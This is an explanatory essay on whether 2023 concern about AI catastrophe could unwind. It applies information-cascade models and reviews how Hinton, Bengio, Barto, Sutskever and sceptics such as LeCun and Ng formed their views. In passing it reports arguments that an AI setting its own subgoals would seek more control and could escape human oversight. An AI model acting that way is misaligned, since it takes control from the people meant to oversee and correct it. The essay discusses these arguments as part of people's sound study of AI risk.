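# Could the 2023 rise in concern about AI catastrophe unwind?

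## How opinion that rests on other people's opinion can reverse

In 2023 many prominent AI researchers and executives began to say publicly, including in open letters, that AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. A view like this can spread because many people reach it separately, because they all look at the same evidence, or because they take the word of those who spoke before them. Economists have shown that when people take one another's word, the resulting agreement can be wide, sincere and reasonable for each person who joins it, and still reverse on very little new information. If the 2023 concern rests mostly on a few early voices, it could unwind, meaning it could fall much further than new evidence about AI would justify. How likely that is depends on how people came to hold the concern and on what exactly would fall.

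### Four quantities

An AI catastrophe here means human extinction caused by AI, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. "Concern" about it covers at least four things.

A person's private estimate is the probability they actually assign to AI catastrophe. Nobody can observe it directly, but anonymous surveys come closest because respondents have little to gain or lose by their answers. Stated concern is what a person says or signs in public. Public worry is the share of the general population who tell pollsters they fear AI catastrophe. Policy salience is how much attention governments and legislators give the subject.

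Researchers' private estimates, their stated concern, public worry and policy salience can easily change independently of one another. Take a researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, signs a warning one year and declines to sign another the next. Her private estimate may not have moved. She may think one signature was enough, dislike the wording, or have a new employer who would mind. Social scientists call it preference falsification when people misrepresent their views in public because of the expected consequences. Her silence lowers stated concern but is little evidence of a change in her estimate. Public worry can rise while researchers grow calmer, because most people who answer polls do not follow researchers' arguments and respond instead to the news and their own experience of AI products. Policy salience can drop because legislators have limited time and often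 leave an unsolved problem for a newer one, a pattern known as the issue-attention cycle.

The four are linked. Legislators listen to prominent scientists, and newspapers report what they sign, so a fall in stated concern may lower policy salience some months later. But someone who sees that ministers no longer mention extinction has seen only a fall in policy salience. The economic theory of cascades is mainly about visible acts, so it applies first to stated concern. It applies to private estimates to the extent that people form them by watching what others say and sign.

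### The cascade model

Two papers independently presented the theory in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt a course of action. Each has a private signal, which is evidence that others can infer only from what that person does. Each also sees what everyone before them did, but not why. They all want to make the right choice, and nobody gains anything by conforming.

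The first person has only her own signal, so her act reveals it. The next few acts add a few more signals to the record. Fairly soon the record outweighs any one person's evidence, and it makes sense for the next person to follow it whatever his own signal is. This is an information cascade. Once it has started, acts no longer reveal signals, so each newcomer faces the same record as the person before and does the same thing. The three economists proved, under mild assumptions, that the chance of a cascade approaches certainty as the line grows, and they found that the cascade will often be on the wrong choice.

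Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gave an example with two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred people know beforehand that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have done so with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee called the harm her choice does to the people behind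 her the "herd externality".

When the first person in line is slightly better informed than the rest, the group acts on less evidence. If the first person's evidence is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right 67% of the time, the second person defers to the first, as do all the rest, and the whole line acts on a single signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this research, calls such people fashion leaders. It mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from deferring. Opinion about a technical danger tends to form in the opposite order, with the most eminent people heard most from the start.

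Public warnings about AI only partly fit the cascade model. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch looked for real-world cases in which people act in sequence, learn more from what others do than from what they say, and face no penalties for acting differently. A warning about AI often comes with an argument that readers can weigh separately from who signed it, which weakens the case for a cascade but doesn't rule one out. In one version of the model in the 2021 review, each person also sees the private signal of the person just before, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever. The reviewers note that people do discuss their reasons, but often without passing on all the reasons they got from others.

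A stricter condition is that nobody can have private evidence strong enough to overrule the crowd. If some people in the line occasionally have evidence of unlimited strength, the group eventually gets the answer right, though this can take a very long time. A researcher with decisive evidence that the danger was small, or large, would be one such person. It is doubtful that anyone has such evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened.

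### A worked example

Suppose people are deciding whether the danger from AI is large enough to deserve a public warning. Someone who privately thinks extinction is unlikely can still be right to answer "yes", since a 5% chance might be enough. Yes and no start out equally likely to be right. Each person's private signal points to the right answer two times in three, and a person whose evidence balances exactly follows her own signal. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) describes a classroom game with the same rules. An urn holds two balls of one colour and one of another. Students come up in turn, and each draws a ball in secret and then announces a guess at the majority colour.

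A yes signal is twice as likely when yes is the right answer as when no is (2/3 against 1/3), so by Bayes' rule it doubles the odds that yes is right. A no signal halves those odds.

The odds start at 1 to 1. The first person says yes, which reveals a yes signal, and the odds become 2 to 1. The second person also says yes. If her signal had been no, her odds would have been 1 to 1, leaving her undecided, and she would have followed her signal and said no. So her yes also reveals a yes signal, and the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%.

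A third person with a no signal halves the odds, from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1. That still favours yes, so he says yes, as he would have with a yes signal. His answer doesn't reveal which signal he had, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 for the next person. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after him. After 102 people in a row have said yes, the odds are still 4 to 1.

So the unanimous crowd has a 20% chance of being wrong, the figure that *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) also gives for the urn game. One person acting alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching a hundred others reduces the chance of error by only 13 percentage points. If all 102 people had shown their signals, a typical split would have been 68 to 34. A lead of 34 signals gives odds of 2^34 to 1, or about 17 billion to 1, that the majority is right.

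Cascades also start early. In this example, the first two people disagree with probability 4/9. If they do, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is (4/9)^5, or under 2%.

The result depends somewhat on how undecided people choose. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model they toss a coin, so an observer cannot be sure that the second yes reflects a yes signal. Two yeses in a row then give odds of only 5 to 2, or a 71% chance, that yes is right.

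### Breaking a cascade and reversing it

Suppose everyone then sees the same new piece of evidence, a public signal that points to no and is exactly as strong as one person's private signal. It halves the odds to 2 to 1. If the next person's own signal is yes, she is at 4 to 1 and says yes. If it is no, she is at 1 to 1, undecided, and says no. Her answer again depends on her own signal, so others can learn from it, and this one public signal has ended the cascade after 102 identical acts.

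A small public signal is enough to overturn opinion formed in a cascade, because people stop using their own evidence as soon as the record of earlier choices slightly outweighs it. The next person is therefore always close to indifferent, however many people have already followed. Under the coin-toss rule, an even weaker public signal is enough. If the record gives odds of 5 to 2, any contrary public signal stronger than 5 to 4 (evidence that is right about 56% of the time) makes the next person's choice depend on her own signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) contrasted this fragility with conformity that comes from penalties on dissenters, a taste for fitting in, or the practical benefits of doing what others do. In those cases, each new adherent makes the agreement harder to break.

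A cascade can end without reversing. When the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of yes, the next person says yes with probability 5/9. There is a 2/3 chance that yes is right, in which case her signal points to yes two times in three, which contributes 4/9. There is a 1/3 chance that no is right, in which case her signal wrongly points to yes one time in three, which adds 1/9. If she says yes, the odds return to 4 to 1 and the old cascade resumes. If she says no, which has probability 4/9, the odds become even, and a yes cascade and a no cascade are then equally likely. The chance that the whole line ends up saying no is therefore 4/9 times 1/2, or about 22%.

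That figure averages over two situations. The chance of a reversal is only 1 in 15 if yes is the right answer, but 8 in 15 if yes is wrong. Breaking a cascade reveals evidence that people had kept to themselves, and that evidence tends to point to the right answer.

Several contrary public signals, all arriving before anyone else acts, would change the picture like this:

| Contrary public signals | Odds on yes | Chance that everyone ends up saying no |
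|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 in 9 (22%) |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 in 2 (50%) |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 7 in 9 (78%) |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | certain |

So a fragile opinion need not reverse. After one setback of ordinary strength, by far the most likely outcome is that people waver and then carry on as before.

When a reversal does happen, though, it looks far too large for its cause. The public signal alone justifies a drop from 80% to 67%. The rest of the drop, to 20%, comes from private evidence that people already had but only now reveal through their actions. Those actions also swing further than beliefs. The belief an observer could form from the record falls from 80% to 20%, while the share of newcomers who say yes falls from all to none. This is one reason to expect stated concern to be more volatile than private estimates, even among entirely sincere people.

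The mere suspicion that things have changed can have a similar effect. The 2021 review gives an example in which, after a hundred people have acted, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance that it is now different. The next person goes back to relying on her own signal, and the probability that the common behaviour flips is a little over 9%, nearly double the probability that the right answer has changed. The right answer about AI plausibly does change as systems and safeguards change, so in this model some swings in opinion would occur without anyone making a mistake.

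Public evidence that keeps arriving steadies opinion in the long run. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated the probability that a line of people is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person, when private signals are right 75% of the time. It is 0.81 with no public evidence, 0.86 with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 0.98 with ten. If people have had years of public evidence about AI to digest, their opinion now depends less on who happened to speak first.

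Real cases are usually harder to interpret than the arithmetic, because people who stop following each other and people who learn something new can produce the same rise and fall. The same economists cite a New Mexico village of 84 maize growers, where a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as the old one went from no users in 1945 to 60% of growers in 1947, and back to 3% two years later. They offer it as a possible example of a wrong cascade that corrected itself. But the growers dropped the seed because they had decided that the maize tasted worse, which is evidence about the seed itself.

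### Signatures and probabilities

The third person in the example said yes whatever his signal was. If he had instead stated a probability, he would have said 67% with a no signal and 89% (odds of 8 to 1) with a yes signal. Listeners could then have inferred his signal, so the fourth person would have had one more piece of evidence than the third, and no cascade would have formed.

A person either signs a letter or does not, so a signature from someone who is 67% confident looks the same as one from someone who is 89% confident. Cascades depend on this loss of detail. When people can adjust their actions by small degrees, and have reason to, their actions always reflect some of their own evidence, so later people can keep learning from them. Letters are therefore more prone to cascades than surveys that ask for a number.

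An anonymous survey might even recover the individual signals that a letter hides. If the hundred followers in the example were asked how likely yes was to be right, those with yes signals would answer 89% and those with no signals 67%. About two thirds would give the higher figure if yes was right, and about one third if it was wrong. A hundred answers would therefore leave little doubt about whether yes was right, even though all hundred people had signed.

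Adding a few more options to a form does not necessarily help. In the 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues take a case where the truth is either 0 or 1, each person's signal is right 70% of the time, and the penalty is the square of the error. With only 0 and 1 to choose from, the first person follows her signal and expects a loss of 0.3. If she can also choose one half, she expects a loss of 0.25 from doing so, whichever signal she has. She therefore chooses one half, her choice reveals nothing, and everyone behind her does the same. With five options, the group's error falls from 0.5 to under 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three. Readers could learn less from a letter with an extra box for "somewhat concerned" than from one with a plain yes or no.

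Another drawback of open letters is that readers see who signed but not who declined, and usually have no idea how many people received the letter. The 2021 review describes a model of this situation, in which people see how many others adopted something but not how many had the choice. Cascades then run only toward adopting. Once people have some idea of how many came before them, a short list of names suggests that many looked and said no.

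The probability a survey respondent gives may already reflect what she picked up from other people. If people treat each other's numbers as separate judgements, they count the earliest opinions many times. The review calls this correlation neglect, and describes a model by the economists Eyster and Rabin in which people commit it in an extreme form. Although they share their exact beliefs rather than coarse signals of them, they still become highly confident in mistaken views. Exact reports therefore protect against a cascade only when the people who hear them allow for how much the reports overlap.

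### Following others and sharing the same evidence

Agreement among a hundred people can carry less information than a hundred independent judgements would. The effective number of signals in a group is the number of fully independent judgements that would carry as much information as the group's overlapping ones. In the worked example, the effective number is two for a group of 102 people.

Agreement can provide as little evidence as it does in a cascade even when nobody follows anyone else. Suppose a hundred researchers each read the same test of the same AI system and conclude that the danger deserves a warning, without knowing what the others think. If the test is their only evidence, their agreement amounts to one signal. An observer who counts it as a hundred makes the same mistake as one who counts each follower in a cascade as a separate signal.

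Different things would undo the two kinds of agreement. In the cascade, most people have set aside evidence of their own, and some of it points the other way. A small shock leads them to use it, and opinion can then shift much further than the shock alone would justify. The hundred readers of the test have set no evidence aside. If the test turns out to be faulty, they all change their minds together, as they should. If other evidence outweighs it, they change their minds by as much as that evidence justifies. A famous colleague's loss of interest in the subject gives them no reason to change their minds, unless the colleague has found something wrong with the test.

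Cascades and shared evidence also differ in how much support they give an opinion. A cascade always rests on little evidence, because people stop adding to the record once it slightly outweighs one person's evidence. Shared evidence can be weak or very strong. If the test were worth odds of 20 to 1, a contrary signal that halves the odds would leave them at 10 to 1, and nobody would change what they do. If it were worth only 4 to 1, the same signal would leave the readers at 2 to 1, or 67%. That matches the people in the broken cascade, but the readers would have no hidden doubts that could reduce their confidence further.

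Who changes their mind also matters. If the first person in the cascade admits that her signal was worthless, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If she reveals that it pointed to no, they fall to 1:1. If the hundredth person admits that he was only following the others, the odds stay the same, because a careful observer had already assumed this.

People who ignore the crowd make cascades less dangerous. Peres and colleagues added players to the urn game who announce their own draw whatever the others have said, and assumed that nobody can tell who these players are. Wrong cascades then eventually break, provided that independent players do not become rare too quickly. In the best long-run arrangement, the chance that a player is independent is inversely proportional to that player's place in line. For an urn with two balls against one, this means that roughly the first 35 players act independently,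 and about one in ten does by the 350th. A scientific field in which some people habitually disregard fashion is closer to this model than to the pure cascade.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They paid subjects for correctly predicting which of two possible urns was in use. Each subject saw a private draw from the hidden urn and then made a public prediction in turn. In theory, later subjects should ignore their own draws if the first predictions match, and they did in most of the rounds where this situation arose.

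Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues point out in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that in Anderson and Holt's six-person sequences, subjects whose draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. Goeree and colleagues then ran sequences of 20 and 40 people. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 25 of their 322 sequences, and broke in the other 297. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had a draw that contradicted it. When a cascade gave way to one on the opposite answer, the change more often corrected an error than created one.

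Other experiments seem to point the other way. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2005), in *Are Longer Cascades More Stable?*, examined data from several laboratories and found that people follow a bigger crowd more readily, even though the added followers should provide no new information. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, let a second group see the guesses of a first. The second group had better private information and should always have relied on it. When that information contradicted the cascade, they broke the cascade only a third of the time, and only 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses. The beliefs they reported grew firmer with each extra guess.

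These findings are compatible because even when most people follow a cascade, someone in a long sequence will probably break it. In a correct cascade with signals that are right two times in three, a third of people hold a contrary signal. If a quarter of them break away, and so do about 5% of the others, the rate in Anderson and Holt's data, each person has about a 12% chance of breaking the cascade. Over the 18 turns left after the first two in a 20-person sequence, the chance of at least one break is nearly 90%. Goeree and colleagues saw breaks in 78 of 90 such sequences.

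Real people treat the size of a crowd as evidence, so a cascade among them can survive a setback that would break it in the worked example. But this also makes them more confident in their opinion than its basis justifies, and if the crowd's growth helped persuade them, they may well change their minds when it shrinks.

### What to expect of concern about AI

If the concern of 2023 was a cascade, people should have come forward soon after a few eminent ones did, and with few reasons of their own. A sudden rush is only weak evidence of this. In some models everyone waits for the best-informed person and then acts at once, but people who read the same news on the same day also speak up together. Anonymous estimates are better evidence. In a cascade, they should vary more than the signatures suggest, with many signatories more doubtful than their signatures imply. A disappointing year for AI,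 or one well-known signatory's change of mind, could then cause a disproportionate drop in stated concern, with private estimates falling less. Even so, in the worked example, a recovery is more likely than a reversal after a single setback. Concern that outlasted several setbacks in a row would be hard to explain as a cascade, unless people were giving the size of the crowd too much weight, as they do in laboratory experiments.

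If researchers had instead formed their views independently, many would have held similar estimates before the letters, for different reasons, and the letters would have changed mainly what they were willing to say. Six independent signals, each as strong as those in the example, would give odds of 64 to 1, and one contrary signal would reduce them to 32 to 1. No single event or defection should therefore change anyone's estimate much. Stated concern could still drop for career reasons or from fatigue, but anonymous surveys would show that estimates had hardly changed.

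If people were mostly responding to shared evidence, especially what they could see AI systems do, their estimates of the risk should rise and fall with that evidence, even among people who pay no attention to each other. More capable systems would raise concern again after a lull, whether or not the same people led the warnings. Concern would fall a lot only if something overturned the evidence, such as a long halt in progress or a convincing demonstration that people can keep very capable systems under control.

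## 2023: who warned, in what order, and how independently

People who join a cascade have few reasons of their own. Many of the researchers who warned about AI in 2023 gave their reasons at the time in essays, interviews and testimony, so we can check what they said they were relying on. The best-known signatories gave much fuller explanations than the rest, and people do not always know what persuaded them, but the accounts are detailed enough to show where they overlap.

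### March to November

Before 2023, most of the leading figures in the field thought human-level AI was far off. According to a commenter under V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, thought it was ridiculously far away. The commenter said that Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, also thought advanced AI was far from imminent. A few people were already worried. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as saying in 2011 that the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published a book warning of the danger, *Human Compatible*, in 2019.

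OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, dated its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days later. The letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In support, it cited Russell's book, *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a critique of language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, although Bender considers talk of AI doom a distraction from present harms.

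Bengio signed the pause letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. He published his reasons on 5 April. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton was leaving Google. Hinton had not signed the letter, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he was still a Google employee.

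On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that none of Meta's other leaders had either.

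Eight days later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety, which was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration did not mention extinction. The hosts also asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. The summit was a high point in policymakers' attention to AI risk, but it added little evidence about the danger itself, since the governments had mostly heard from the same scientists and company heads who had spoken out in the spring.

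The May statement came eleven weeks after the release of GPT-4. Warnings this close together are only weak evidence of a cascade, so the reasons people gave are more informative than the dates.

### What a signature on the pause letter meant

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked people why they had signed the pause letter. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

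Hardly any of these signatories expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both its request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. But they agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and they wanted to get somebody's attention. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Others wanted regulators to act sooner, or the public to know how poorly even the developers understood their own systems.

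Their worries were just as varied. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer vision researcher, was most worried about countries using AI as a weapon. Vardi expected more convincing phishing emails. Others mentioned disinformation, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and power concentrating in a few companies. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count of how many feared AI catastrophe, but report that most did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main worry was human extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of extinction was enough reason not to build more powerful AI.

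Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and signatories who felt that the press had misread them may have been more willing to reply. The Future of Life Institute had also approached many of the early signatories personally, so they may differ from those who signed later. But the bias would have to be very large if the pause letter's signatories generally feared extinction.

Many of the signatories had never assigned a high probability to AI catastrophe, so if they stopped signing letters in 2024 or 2025, that would not mean they had lowered their estimate.

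The interviews also show that signing differed from the cascade model in two ways. First, the institute collected hundreds of signatures before it made the letter public, so those signatories had no public list to follow. Second, although some of them did know about other names, those names could be a reason to sign even for someone who learned nothing about AI from them. Baeza-Yates, for example, expected the letter to have an impact because of who the main signatories were. A more prominent letter is more useful, so people who sign for that reason make signing more attractive to the next person. Their agreement is harder to break than a cascade, at least while the campaign is going well, but it is poor evidence that the danger is real.

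### Hinton's reasons

Hinton gave the most distinctive argument of the 2023 signatories. According to a transcript in nbaradar's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he changed his mind because of research he was doing at Google. He had been trying to design language models that run on analog hardware, which would use much less power than digital computers. In the process, he came to appreciate what digital computers do better.

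Hinton laid out the argument in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises. An analog machine can save energy by exploiting the peculiarities of its own hardware, but what it learns is then tied to that hardware and lost when the hardware fails. It can pass on its knowledge only by having another machine imitate its answers, which is slow, much like teaching a person. Digital machines can run thousands of identical copies of a model, each learning from different data, and then average the changes to their internal settings so that every copy gains what the others learned. They can also use backpropagation, a learning method that works better at large scale than any yet found for analog hardware. Brains are like analog machines in these respects. Hinton concluded that large digital systems are probably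 much better than brains at acquiring knowledge and might soon be much more intelligent than people.

Hinton also pointed to what existing systems could do. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better. Two days after the news of his departure, he told a conference that GPT-4 was starting to do commonsense reasoning and knew about a thousand times as much as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

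That explains why he expected AI to become smarter than people. His arguments that this would be dangerous were older and less technical. One was that an AI system that can set its own subgoals will find that more control helps with almost any goal. Bostrom had made this argument in *Superintelligence* nine years earlier. Lazarus also records Hinton's challenge to name a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. The only example Hinton could think of was a baby controlling its mother, which works because evolution has made mothers unable to bear the crying.

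Hinton seems to have relied more on his own judgment than on other people's. His reasons came partly from his own research, partly from PaLM, which he could observe from inside Google, and partly from publicly available evidence and arguments. He talked regularly with Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then chief scientist at OpenAI, and described him as "quite concerned", but he did not offer Sutskever's concern, or anyone else's, as a reason for his own.

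His evidence was also stronger on some points than on others. When Lazarus pressed him for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity, he said that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should say 50%. Other people learn little from that number because it reflects ignorance. They could learn more from the comparison between brains and digital computers, which they could check for themselves.

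### Bengio's reasons

Bengio's reasons for concern about AI changed during 2023. In April he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but had changed his mind because AI had accelerated unexpectedly. His main fear was that people would use AI to manipulate politics and concentrate power. He mentioned systems that might deviate from human goals, but he called long-term risks uncertain and distanced himself from much of what others had written about existential risk. In early May he was still most worried about disinformation, cyberattacks and threats to democracy, according to Fortune (2023).

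In August, Bengio gave his fullest account of how his view changed, with a different emphasis than before, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read Russell's book before it came out in 2019 and followed the argument, but still thought AI research was on a good path. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but over the next month or two he became increasingly impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2" and had thought was a major missing ingredient. As far as he could tell, the improvement had come mostly from more computing power and more or better data.

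Bengio's own research also played a part, because he had spent more than two years on a new method for training large networks that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He had previously expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now he said, with 90% confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the same year, gave the same range with 95% confidence, so the figures are clearly rough.

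He credited Hinton's Cambridge lecture for the next step in his reasoning, from human-level to superhuman AI. He repeated the argument about copies that share what they learn, and contrasted this sharing with human speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. He began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio therefore drew on other people more openly than Hinton did. He took an argument from Hinton that he was well qualified to judge, which is different from taking Hinton's word. He had also known Russell's argument for about four years, but it took seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4 to make him change course. Neither fact fits a pure cascade. But if Hinton's comparison between brains and computers is wrong, both men are wrong for the same reason, so treating their warnings as two separate judgements counts that comparison twice.

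### Other signatories

Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, signed both the pause letter and the May statement. His reasons came from experience and did not depend on GPT-4. He told Struckman and Kupiec about a problem he knew from his own field. A system will find whatever best satisfies the objective people wrote down, and nobody knows in advance what that will be. He credited the point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He also compared AI companies unfavourably with civil engineers, who do not test a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it.

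Sutskever gave a different technical reason in 2023, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes. Companies train their models to behave well by having people rate the answers. He argued that this will stop working once the models are much smarter than their raters. He had direct knowledge of how OpenAI trained its models, which most outsiders lacked. But he had studied under Hinton and the two were in regular contact, so neither formed his view in isolation from the other.

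Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave less detail. He told the US Senate in May that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and he asked for regulation. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained that senators had twice asked Altman for his worst-case scenario and received only a general answer about significant harm. Altman knew about unreleased systems, but his audience had to guess how much that knowledge had contributed to his warning. His company also stood to gain or lose from any new rules.

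None of these people said they were worried because others were. This is some evidence that they thought independently, but people seldom give that reason even when it applies. Most of the 350 signatories of the May statement left no explanation as detailed as Bengio's or Hinton's. The evidence for independent thinking is strongest for the most prominent people, but that is also compatible with a cascade, in which the first few people rely on their own evidence and others follow them.

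### Those who did not sign

LeCun had as much standing as Hinton or Bengio and had seen the same models but, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, he considered the danger from general AI a solvable engineering problem. He had taken the recent progress into account. Bengio told the Senate in July that all three Turing Award winners had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

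A formula in Bengio's *FAQ* helps to show how they could agree about progress and still disagree about danger. Bengio asked readers to put probabilities on four statements, on the assumption that governments make no major changes to regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
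- C: if so, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

Someone who puts all four at 50% gets a risk of about 19%. If they had put A at 10% before seeing GPT-4, their estimate would have been about 4%. So evidence of faster progress can multiply the estimate by five without changing anyone's mind about whether AI is controllable. But someone 95% confident in D gets a risk of about 2%, even with A at 50%. LeCun's view that engineers can make AI safe would mean a low probability for C, a high one for D, or both. GPT-4 was strong evidence about A but much weaker evidence about the other three.

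Unlike LeCun, Ng said he did not understand the argument for extinction at all. In *Existential Risk?*, a June letter to readers, Ng (2023) listed bias, inaccurate answers, job losses and concentration of power as the real risks, and argued that AI's benefits outweighed them. He noted that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings about a decade earlier, when deep learning was new. Still, he felt obliged to keep an open mind because he greatly respected some of the people who had signed, and he planned to ask several people to explain how AI could cause extinction.

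Ng was in a similar position to the third person in the urn game, because his own evidence conflicted with the visible choices of people he respected. If he had acted as the model predicts, he would have signed. Instead he asked for their reasons, which let him judge the concern by more than the number of people who shared it.

Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". He blamed hype, and wanted regulators to deal with systems that were already making inaccurate and prejudiced decisions in policing, justice and job interviews. Mhairi Aitken, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, suspected technology companies of using distant scenarios to draw attention away from their own decisions.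 Tony Cohn, a professor at the University of Leeds, said language models could not reliably construct complex plans, and that human-level AI was not imminent and would probably need other methods as well. Even so, he thought planning for much more powerful systems should start immediately.

Several of these objections could be true even if the danger is real. Companies may talk about extinction because it suits them, and regulators may neglect present harms, but neither would show that extinction is impossible or that future harms are unlikely. Cohn's objection bears more directly on the probability of catastrophe, but it describes the models of 2023 and weakens as models get better at planning. LeCun's depends on how good future safety methods turn out to be, which nobody could determine from the models available in 2023.

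Sceptics can also follow one another, so a count of them needs the same discount for overlap as a count of people who are worried. Sharkey, Aitken and the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz all said that talk of extinction distracts from more pressing problems. Ng relied on Bender for the same point, and on the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning for the claim that a quiet majority of AI researchers did not share the alarm.

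### Making concern visible

In its introduction, the Center for AI Safety's May *Statement on AI Risk* gives two aims: to help people voice concern about severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures already shared it. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A hundred researchers can all be worried and each think they are nearly alone. If they all see the same list of names, they learn that they are not, and that their colleagues know this too.

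Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concern only in private. He said many people in AI wrongly believed that only a handful of their colleagues were worried. If he was right, stated concern rose in 2023 partly because preference falsification ended and people began to say publicly what they already believed. This can happen very quickly, even if private estimates of the risk don't change, because each person who speaks makes it safer for the next.

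Hendrycks had an interest in describing events this way, and he offered no numbers, but Hinton's conduct supports him. Hinton told Lazarus he had wanted to leave Google partly because anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some extent. Legg's 2011 answer also shows that at least one signatory had taken the possibility seriously for years. Bengio is a counterexample, since by his own account he changed his mind.

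Organisers cannot easily make concern visible without also encouraging others to follow. According to Roose, the organisers first showed the statement to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed. A junior researcher who saw Hinton's name could have taken it as permission to say what she already thought, or as evidence that the danger was greater than she had believed. We cannot tell which from her signature alone.

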